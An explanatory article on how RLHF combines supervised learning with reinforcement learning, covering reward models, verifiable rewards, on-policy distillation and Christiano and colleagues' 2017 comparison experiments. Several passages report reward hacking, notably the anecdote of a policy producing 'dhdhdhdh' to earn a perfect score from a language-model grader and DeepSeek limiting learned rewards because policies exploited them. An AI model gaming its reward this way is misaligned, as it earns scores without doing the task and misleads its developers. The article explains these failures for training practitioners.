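# Using a learned reward model inside reinforcement learning: how RLHF combines supervised learning with trial and error

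## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the step between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer, in tasks where nobody can write down a formula for what they prefer. It combines two kinds of machine learning. Developers first fit a model to human judgments, which is supervised learning. A second model then learns by trial and error, with the first model's scores as its reward, which is reinforcement learning. The method became widely known through InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, and through ChatGPT soon after. Training recipes have grown more elaborate since, but according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, modern models trained this way still start with supervised training on example answers and then use a mixture of other methods.

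Summarising forum posts is a useful example of both kinds of learning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips because tomorrow he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, on his first real date. His own summary mentions a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", and someone who read only that line could easily think the date was with his partner of three years. A model trained on human-written summaries produced a plainer version, about a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. A model trained with RLHF mentioned the first ever date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. There is no single correct summary of the post, but most people could say which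 of these three they prefer.

### Learning from a correct answer

In supervised learning, each input comes with the output the model should give, called the supervised target. The model makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the target, and an optimiser slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the loss.

A language model fits this scheme easily. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; sampling one token, appending it and repeating the process yields a whole response. To train the model on the beach post, the developer feeds in the post, x, together with a summary that a person wrote, the demonstration, and uses each token of the demonstration in turn as the target:

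loss = −Σₜ log π(dₜ | x, d₁ … dₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability and dₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at 0.4 it adds 0.92. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the log probability of the given target. With θ for the parameters and α for a small step size, the update for one token is

change in θ = α · ∇ log π(dₜ | x, d₁ … dₜ₋₁)

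where ∇ log π stands for the direction in which a change of the parameters makes that token more likely fastest. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this rule to a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A thirty-token demonstration supplies thirty targets, one for every step the model takes.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning has no such targets. The model that is learning to act, called the policy, is given a situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the aim is to maximize the average total reward per episode. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is positive while the room stays near its target temperature. At first the thermostat switches at random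 and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, without anyone supplying the right setting.

A language model can be treated as a reinforcement learning policy. The state is the post plus the tokens the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over that token. In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, and the model then receives a single reward for the entire summary. This is a rather odd reinforcement learning problem, since the only change between actions is that the text grows by one token, and many implementations treat the whole response as one action.

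The update rule follows from a short calculation, which Lambert sets out in full. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy produces summary y, and R(y) for the reward of that summary. The average reward is J = Σ p(y) R(y), summed over every possible summary. Nobody can compute that sum, but because ∇p = p ∇ log p, its gradient is itself an average:

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇ log p(y) ]

A developer can estimate an average by sampling a few summaries. Since log p(y) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, the reward for a whole sampled summary scales the gradient for each of its tokens. The calculation doesn't differentiate R, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, such as a game, a program, a person or another neural network.

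Raw rewards make for noisy updates. If all summaries score between 6 and 8, the rule pushes every one of them up, the bad ones included, and only differences in the size of the push carry any information. The remedy, already present in Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. What remains is the advantage, A: how much better an action or response turned out than expected. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post and they earn 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.5. The average is 7, so the advantages are +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient as it was and can reduce the noise considerably. The rule becomes

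change in θ = α · A · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

with aₜ for the token that the policy sampled and sₜ for the text before it. In words: raise the log probability of what the policy sampled, weighted by its advantage. A negative advantage turns the push around and makes the token less likely.

The two rules are nearly alike, but they differ in whose token they use, the demonstrator's or the policy's, and in the weight in front of it. Suppose a summary can open with only three words, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.7 ("Going"), 0.2 ("First") and 0.1 ("Nervous"). If the demonstration opens with "First", the supervised rule changes the raw scores behind those probabilities by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, times the step size. The raw score of the demonstrated word rises and the others fall, even if the model would seldom have chosen that word itself. Now suppose the policy samples "Going" and the finished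 summary earns an advantage of −0.5. The changes, again times the step size, are −0.15, +0.10 and +0.05. The raw score of "Going" falls, and those of the other two words rise in proportion to the probability they already had, regardless of which is better. The policy can learn about "Nervous" only by sampling it, which happens one time in ten, and the score it then receives is for the whole summary rather than the opening word. Working out which tokens earned the score is the problem of credit assignment.

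### What people can recognise but not supply

Rewards may still be useful to a developer who has good demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why training a model to imitate human summaries falls short of producing good ones. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones. And in use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, which may drift away from anything in the training text.

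For other tasks, people cannot demonstrate the behaviour at all. A robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's is hard to steer by hand, and in swarm robotics a person can hardly act as one robot among many. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli observed in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that an expert who cannot demonstrate the desired behaviour may still recognise it, or say which of two attempts comes closer to it.

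Writing the reward as a formula is no easier. For summaries, the traditional formula is ROUGE, which counts overlaps with a reference summary, and critics have long complained that it tracks human judgment poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

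The remaining option is for people to give the rewards themselves. This works in principle, but Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Summaries present a similar problem. If each judgment took half a minute, judging a million sampled summaries would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of one person's working time, and the next training run would need a million new judgments.

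### The loop in outline

RLHF reduces the expense by asking people to judge a small share of the outputs and training a model to predict their judgments on the rest. In the summarising example, the procedure is as follows.

1. The policy, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, writes several summaries of each post.
2. People look at pairs of summaries for the same post and say which is better. Each such judgment is a comparison.
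3. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. It takes a post and a summary and returns one number, and training adjusts it until the summaries that people chose tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning rule updates the policy.
5. The improved policy supplies new summaries for people to compare, and the loop can start again.

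Supervised learning enters this procedure at two points, and reinforcement learning at one:

| Stage | Input | Training signal | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A post | The next token of a human-written summary | Supervised |
| Fitting the reward model | A post and two summaries | The person's choice between them | Supervised |
| Training the policy | A post | The reward model's score for the policy's own summary | Reinforcement |

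The middle row makes the combination work. Nobody knows the correct summary of the beach post, so the policy has no target to learn from, but the reward model does, because the person chose one summary over the other. Supervised learning can therefore be used for the easier problem of predicting which summary a person would pick, while the policy still learns what to write, the harder problem, by trial and error.

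The schedule varies. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, judging and fitting at the same time, with each feeding the next. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retraining the models on everything collected so far. In both cases the developers build the reward, whereas classical reinforcement learning treats it as a fixed part of the environment. This gives them more control over the result, but it also means that the policy is trained to maximise an estimate. That estimate rests on a limited number of judgments and may be wrong about unfamiliar outputs, which is one reason developers usually add a penalty (the KL penalty) that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

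### Work before 2017

Researchers had tried most of these pieces separately. Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO, used people's feedback directly as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no model of the people giving it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used supervised learning instead. In their framework, TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A supervised learner predicts that signal from the state and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, which removes most of the credit assignment problem.

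They tested this on Tetris with nine trainers, some of whom could not program. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game, compared with 5 for the best earlier method in their comparison. TAMER learned faster, but search methods that used the game's real score eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. TAMER also needs a person who can judge single moves or short stretches of behaviour as they happen, which suits Tetris better than a task whose results show up late.

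Inverse reinforcement learning contributed the idea of inferring a reward and then training on it. The algorithm starts from an expert's demonstrations, looks for a reward function that scores the expert's behaviour highest, and trains a policy to maximise that function. RLHF follows the same two steps, but inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task.

Preference-based reinforcement learning dropped that requirement. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) presented itself as a first step towards joining preference learning with reinforcement learning, although its preferences between actions came from a known reward and no person took part. In the same year Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, set out a loop that already looks familiar: a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the robot learns an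 estimate of quality from the rankings, and the estimate guides the search for the next policy. They described each policy by a list μ of the fractions of time that the robot spent in different sensor and motor states, and scored it as a weighted sum, w · μ. Fitting the weights was a supervised ranking problem, with the condition

w · μ(better) − w · μ(worse) ≥ 1

for each ranked pair, and a penalty for every violation. The search itself worked by random variation of the policy's parameters and used no policy gradient. Since the expert's patience was the scarce resource, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a method for choosing which policy to show next, and found that a couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems, a car that must rock its way up a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

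Wilson and colleagues shortened what the expert had to look at. Each query showed two short stretches of behaviour that began in the same state and, in three of the four test problems, lasted ten steps. The "expert" was a program that compared each stretch with a hand-designed target policy, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

This earlier work was small in scale and mostly used features chosen by hand and scores that were simple sums of them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues and that their way of asking for comparisons was close to Wilson's. Their 2017 work differed in using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. People judged less than 1% of the agent's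 experience. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert dates the first use of RLHF on language models to 2019, a year before the summaries of the beach post.

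## Choosing the training signal: a correct answer, an automatic check or a learned score

Before collecting comparisons, the developer has to decide whether the task needs a learned reward. Demonstrations are simpler to train on. For some tasks, a program can judge the output by running a unit test on code or comparing a final number with the known answer. A reward from a fixed check like this is called a verifiable reward, and it needs no model of human judgment. Most current recipes use more than one of these signals, each for part of the training.

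### One update under each signal

The three opening words from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.7 ("Going"), 0.2 ("First") and 0.1 ("Nervous"), are enough to show the difference. Suppose that "Nervous" would make the best summary. Every update rule so far multiplies the gradient of one token's log probability by some weight. With respect to the raw scores z behind the probabilities, that gradient is short:

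∂ log p(k) / ∂z(j) = 1 − p(j) if j is the token k, and −p(j) otherwise

A demonstration that opens with "Nervous" therefore changes the three raw scores by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, each multiplied by the step size, so one example is enough to move the model in the right direction.

A single reward is a less direct signal than a correct answer. In the earlier example, the penalty on "Going" made the policy less likely to choose that word, but didn't indicate which of the other two was right.

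Over many samples, the model learns the right answer. Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to a summary that opens with "Nervous" and 0 to any other, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.1.

| Sampled word | How often | Advantage | Change to "Going" | Change to "First" | Change to "Nervous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Going" | 70% | −0.1 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| "First" | 20% | −0.1 | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
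| "Nervous" | 10% | +0.9 | −0.63 | −0.18 | +0.81 |
| Average | | | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

The average reinforcement learning update is the supervised update multiplied by 0.1, the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) in this example. The same relationship holds whenever only one answer earns the reward, because ∇p = p ∇ log p. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check therefore moves the model, on average, in the same direction as training on a demonstration, but the average step shrinks with the pass rate. Most individual updates are small, and an occasional one is large.

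A learned reward can also rank wrong answers against each other. If it scores "Going" 6, "First" 7 and "Nervous" 8, the average updates are −0.28, +0.12 and +0.16. The policy can then improve by moving from "Going" to "First" even if it never writes "Nervous", but only to the extent that the ranking is right.

### Counting the information

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, put the same contrast in bits. Learning the correct answer yields −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model already gave it, so a surprising answer teaches more than an expected one. Learning only whether one's own answer passed yields at most

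H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, which peaks at 1 bit when half of all attempts pass.

| Pass rate | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel thinks the two signals are less evenly matched than they look, even though pass-or-fail rewards do better once the pass rate exceeds 50%. Scaling laws imply that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. If so, a model that starts from scratch spends nearly all its training at pass rates so low that it learns almost nothing from a reward.

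Those figures are bits per answer, and answers can be long. Toby Ord compared the bits per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model well into pretraining can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimated that each token gives it about 3 bits. For reasoning models, he assumed episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, since the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on a competition maths problem. A single pass-or-fail result at the end of such an episode gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agents whose tasks run to a million tokens, the figure is about a hundred times lower again.

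Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described the problem to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* as "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that training spreads the bit over every token of the attempt, so if a solution takes two wrong turns before reaching the right answer, those wrong turns are reinforced too. He called reinforcement learning terrible, but said everything before it was much worse because earlier models could only imitate people.

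These counts are upper limits, as Ord stressed, and a model may learn much less than a signal contains. His rough check on GPT-4 found about 3 bits of storage in the weights for each training token. Patel did the same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and got 0.07 bits. At that figure, the model could have kept only a fortieth of the information that Ord estimated was available to it, though this would still be hundreds of times more than the reasoning reward provides. Partial credit can also raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubted that a model would extract more than a few. A reward model's score can likewise carry more information, but it can't contain more about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train the reward model, as a later section discusses.

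Some bits of information are also more useful than others. Knowing that a proof failed is far more useful to a model that has to write proofs than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning stage of training that used just 3,995 problems with automatic checks. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, a gain that would be hard to predict from the number of bits alone.

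Ord guesses that the drawback is a loss of breadth, with models improving more on the tasks their developers chose than on others. The bit counts don't test this hypothesis.

The counts are still useful for choosing how difficult the problems should be. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the baseline is the average score of a group of responses to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. With 16 responses and a pass rate of 1%, that happens 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore wanted the hardest problems the model could learn from at its current level. For the coding model Mellum 2, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues at JetBrains (2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*) sampled about one and a half times as many responses as they needed and discarded the groups whose rewards were all equal.

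### Where demonstrations fall short

Counted in bits, demonstrations win easily. But those bits describe what the demonstrator did, in situations that the demonstrator got into.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a problem for a learner that imitates an expert over T steps. During training, the learner sees only states that the expert reached. After an error, it may reach a state for which it has no examples, where it is likely to err again. If it errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states, the expected number of errors can grow as fast as T²ε, rather than Tε. For example, a model might write a 1,000-token answer with an error rate of 0.1% per token. If it recovers from each error immediately, the average answer contains one error. If the first error makes every later token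 wrong, the average is 368. That is the worst case, and how close a real model comes to it depends on how well it can recover.

DAgger lets the learner act, then asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner retrains on the old data and the new labels together, and the cycle repeats. In one test, the learner steered a car in a racing game while a human supplied the correct steering. Under DAgger, the learner's extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where u is the extra loss from a single error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts off the racing line can usually steer back, so u is small. Where one mistake is fatal, u grows with T, and the extra loss can grow quadratically, as it can without DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst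 case, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses.

As Stiennon and colleagues noted, the loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a harmless synonym. Suppose a demonstration mentions the "festival" where the young man met his date, and the model gives this word a probability of 0.2. The token adds 1.61 to the loss whether the remaining 0.8 is on "party", an acceptable substitute, or on "funeral", which changes the meaning. The loss also gives bad demonstrations the same weight as good ones.

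In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed that answers written by people often omit the reflection and checking that a good solution requires. A model that copies such answers gets no practice at either. They also noted that imitation limits a model's performance to that of its examples.

In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain some of this difference, since controlling for length lowered the preference for the models trained on feedback by about five percentage points.

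Demonstrations are still necessary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), reinforcement learning on comparisons used human effort more efficiently than further demonstrations did, but only once the summariser had passed a certain level of quality. The table of pass rates suggests that this is because a model that almost never succeeds learns very little from being told that it failed, whereas it can learn a great deal from being shown the answer.

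### Grading every token of the learner's own work

DAgger can be applied to language models by using a second model as the expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model grades each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning on a final result is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitating a teacher's responses is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

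The grade takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient:

Aₜ = log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(aₜ | sₜ)

Aₜ is negative when the teacher gives a token a lower probability than the student does. The average of −Aₜ over the student's own tokens is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. Training pushes this average towards zero.

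Suppose the teacher gives the three opening words probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the student samples "Going", the advantage is log(0.1/0.7), or −1.95, and the raw scores change by −0.58, +0.39 and +0.19. The update from this one token still doesn't single out "Nervous", but the student receives a grade like this for every token, without having to finish the summary first. A developer can also compare the two models' whole distributions at each step, which directly gives the average update of −0.59, +0.30 and +0.29.

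Thinking Machines illustrates such grades with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but a small Qwen model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalized every token equally.

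Yang and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using only maths and coding problems.

| Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'24 problems solved at least once in 64 tries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

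Distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the computation. The third column suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while learning from the teacher let it solve a few new ones. However, the GPU hours cover only this last step and exclude the reinforcement learning used earlier to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines repeated the comparison in a simpler set-up. After supervised training on 400,000 example solutions, its student model scored 60% on the same test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that supervised training would need two million examples to reach that score, and would use between 9 and 30 times as much compute, depending on whether generating the examples is counted. The two million figure is an extrapolation, so the ratio is accurate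 only if the trend holds.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, the method requires a competent teacher, a tokenizer that both models share, and a student that can already produce responses in a usable format. If the student cannot do this yet, the developer has to begin with demonstrations. Dense grades can also destabilise training. The log ratio has no lower limit, so a few tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can outweigh the rest. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) describes the resulting gradient explosions. *VLA-OPD* (2026) applies the method to robotics, to teach a robot how to recover when it has strayed off course. In this setting, copying the teacher's entire distribution can do harm in states where the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

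A low divergence always means that the teacher would probably approve, which is why Thinking Machines call the signal "unhackable". But it doesn't mean that the answer is correct. If the teacher is wrong, the student learns the same mistake.

### When to use sparse and when to use dense signals

Although learning from a teacher's grades is much more efficient, training on a single score can still be useful for improving the teacher. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how best to use a fixed set of checkable problems to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning directly on that model gave 75.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When they used the same problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher and then distilled it into the small model, they got 79.3%.

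The gain disappeared when the teacher had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The off-the-shelf teacher produced a student that scored 71.5%, well below direct training, and a 14-billion-parameter teacher did little better. The order was the same with Llama models, where the student scored 55.4% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had no reinforcement learning, 59.8% with direct training and 62.1% with the teacher after reinforcement learning. A large teacher is therefore not enough. One of the models has to learn by trial and error what earns the reward, and the larger one is better at this. Dense grades are an efficient way to pass what it learned on to the student.

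Their other results concern the order of the steps. Leaving out a first round of imitation on the teacher's responses lowered the student's score by 1.7 points, and leaving out the grading of the student's own responses lowered it by 3.3. In a separate run, they held back half of the problems. After distillation had brought the student to 75.4%, reinforcement learning on the held-back half raised its score to 78.5%, while the same number of extra updates on problems already used in training added at most 0.3 points. The experiments hold the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computation, so they are most relevant to a developer who is short of checkable problems.

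A laboratory training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes using a smaller model as the teacher and transferring only the change that reinforcement learning made to it, so that the student gains what the teacher learned without dropping to the teacher's overall ability.

Another option is to let the model teach itself from feedback that a pass-or-fail reward throws away. When a program crashes, the test environment usually reports the error and the line that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put that report back into the model's context and have the same model recalculate the probability of each token of its original attempt. Their advantage is

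Aₜ = log π(aₜ | sₜ, feedback) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback but no corrected solution, the model assigns lower probabilities to the few tokens that caused the mistake and nearly the same probabilities as before to the rest of the code.

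On a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. Where the environment returned only a score, Hübotter and colleagues used a successful attempt at the same question as feedback for the failed ones. Accuracy in that setting averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO was ahead on biology after five hours of training. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback on its mistakes, and the gains on programming problems grew with model size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly estimates that self-distillation in general needs 7 to 10 times fewer gradient steps than GRPO to reach the same reasoning performance.

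### Why some developers chose automatic checks

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Guo and colleagues didn't use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models during long training runs, and because retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the procedure. With this simple reward, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

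Karpathy's interview with Patel contains an extreme case of the exploitation they wanted to avoid. A language model was grading solutions to maths problems, and the policy's reward suddenly jumped to what looked like a perfect score. Its solutions began sensibly and then dissolved into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grader had never met in training and happened to rate as certainly correct. Developers can add each such string to the grader's training data, but Karpathy expects that others will always remain. (A later section covers how to notice this and when to stop.)

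Kojic and colleagues had a slightly different reason. A program could unambiguously check the answer to every problem in their training data for Mellum 2, so they saw no need for a reward model whose noise might dominate the gradient. The checks included running code against tests, comparing mathematical expressions and validating output structure. For some coding tasks the reward was the fraction of tests passed, which gives the partial credit that Ord had in mind. However, they also list a language model as a judge for free-form outputs, so in practice they separated checks from learned judgment less strictly than their stated reason implies.

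An automatic check rewards only what its designers chose to test. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, but this did not affect its reward. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the full DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues therefore added demonstrations, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by another DeepSeek model instead of people. Guo and colleagues used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the policy could learn to exploit them.

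During that final stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preferences, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage mixed learned and rule-based rewards, so we can't separate the effect of the learned rewards, but most of the improvement was in user preferences, which a rule could not have scored. Guo and colleagues consider it an open problem to train at scale on tasks such as writing, which have no dependable check.

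Training can also combine automatic checks with learned scores. For general tasks, Yang and colleagues used fixed rules where they could. For questions with a known answer that people might phrase in many ways, they gave a language model the reference answer and asked it to score the response, so that a correct answer wouldn't fail because of its format. For open-ended tasks, they used a reward model trained on human preferences. Over the two stages that followed reasoning training, this broader training raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score on the preference benchmark Arena-Hard from 86.8 to 93.8 but lowered its AIME'24 score from 83.8% to 81.4%. They accepted the drop to make the model more versatile.

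### Matching the signal to the task

The choice of training signal depends first on whether a program can check for success. If it can, the model's pass rate determines whether to start training with that check or with demonstrations. A learned reward is for tasks where people can tell a better response from a worse one but no program can. If a teacher model is available, it can speed up any of these methods for a smaller student.

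| Signal | Suits a task when | What the learner gets | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Good examples exist and the policy rarely succeeds by itself | A target for every token | Errors compound in unfamiliar states, and poor examples count as much as good ones | The thousands of examples that started DeepSeek-R1's training |
| Verifiable reward | A program can check the result and the policy sometimes succeeds | At most 1 bit per episode for pass or fail, more with partial credit | No signal if every attempt fails, and none about qualities outside the check | Code and maths in Mellum 2 |
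| Learned reward | People can compare responses but cannot specify a check | A graded score for each response | The policy can exploit the reward model's errors | Summaries of Reddit posts, and the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1 |
| A teacher's grades | A competent teacher with the same tokenizer exists | A grade for every token of the learner's own response | The student also learns the teacher's mistakes | The smaller Qwen3 models |

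## Collecting human comparisons, and how many are needed

Fitting a reward model requires human judgments, so a developer must decide what to show people, what to ask them about it, whose outputs to show, and when to show new outputs. Christiano and colleagues tested all of these choices in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. These tasks have a built-in score, so the researchers could compare a policy trained on human judgments with one trained on the true reward.

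### How the 2017 experiments worked

A program cut pairs of short clips from recordings of the policy and sent them to a person to compare. The policy acted, people judged the clips, and the reward model learned from their judgments in three separate processes that ran at the same time. None waited for the others, so the policy kept training while people were still judging its earlier behaviour.

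Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour, and for Atari they were also supposed to play the game for five minutes first. They then watched two clips of one to two seconds each and pressed an arrow key to choose left, right, a tie or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the training data.

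The two clips usually began in different situations, unlike the pairs in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Christiano and colleagues therefore told people to ignore how the agent got there, such as how many lives it had left, and to pick the clip in which "better things happen".

The reward model scored every step, and the difference between the two clips' total scores predicted which clip a person would choose (the next section gives the loss). A few thousand judgments about whole clips could therefore train a model to provide a reward for every step the policy took.

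Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that might have revealed the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because a policy can learn that falling is bad from the early ending alone. As a benchmark, they repeated the runs with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

### How close the results came to the true reward

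On eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game.

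| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with only 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came close with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close with simulated comparisons, but never beat the first level with human ones |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched it, even with simulated comparisons |
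| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |

On most games, human judgments worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated judgments. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors judging the same run, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the judgments on narrow parts of a game. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

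The failures in Qbert and Breakout probably have different causes. People's judgments may have helped so little in Qbert because short clips of the game can be confusing. In Breakout, the policy reached a score of about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. Human error can't be the main explanation there, because even training with an error-free simulated judge fell short of training on the true reward.

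Enduro is a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars. A policy that drives almost at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the true reward is sparse and the policy learns little from it. The simulated judge has the same problem because its preferences depend only on the score. People, however, tended to prefer clips in which the car was making progress towards passing others. The reward model learned this preference, so the policy could be rewarded for progress before it had overtaken any cars.

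People comparing clips of Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer those in which it was standing upright, and their judgments also produced a much better policy than the simulated ones did. The true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

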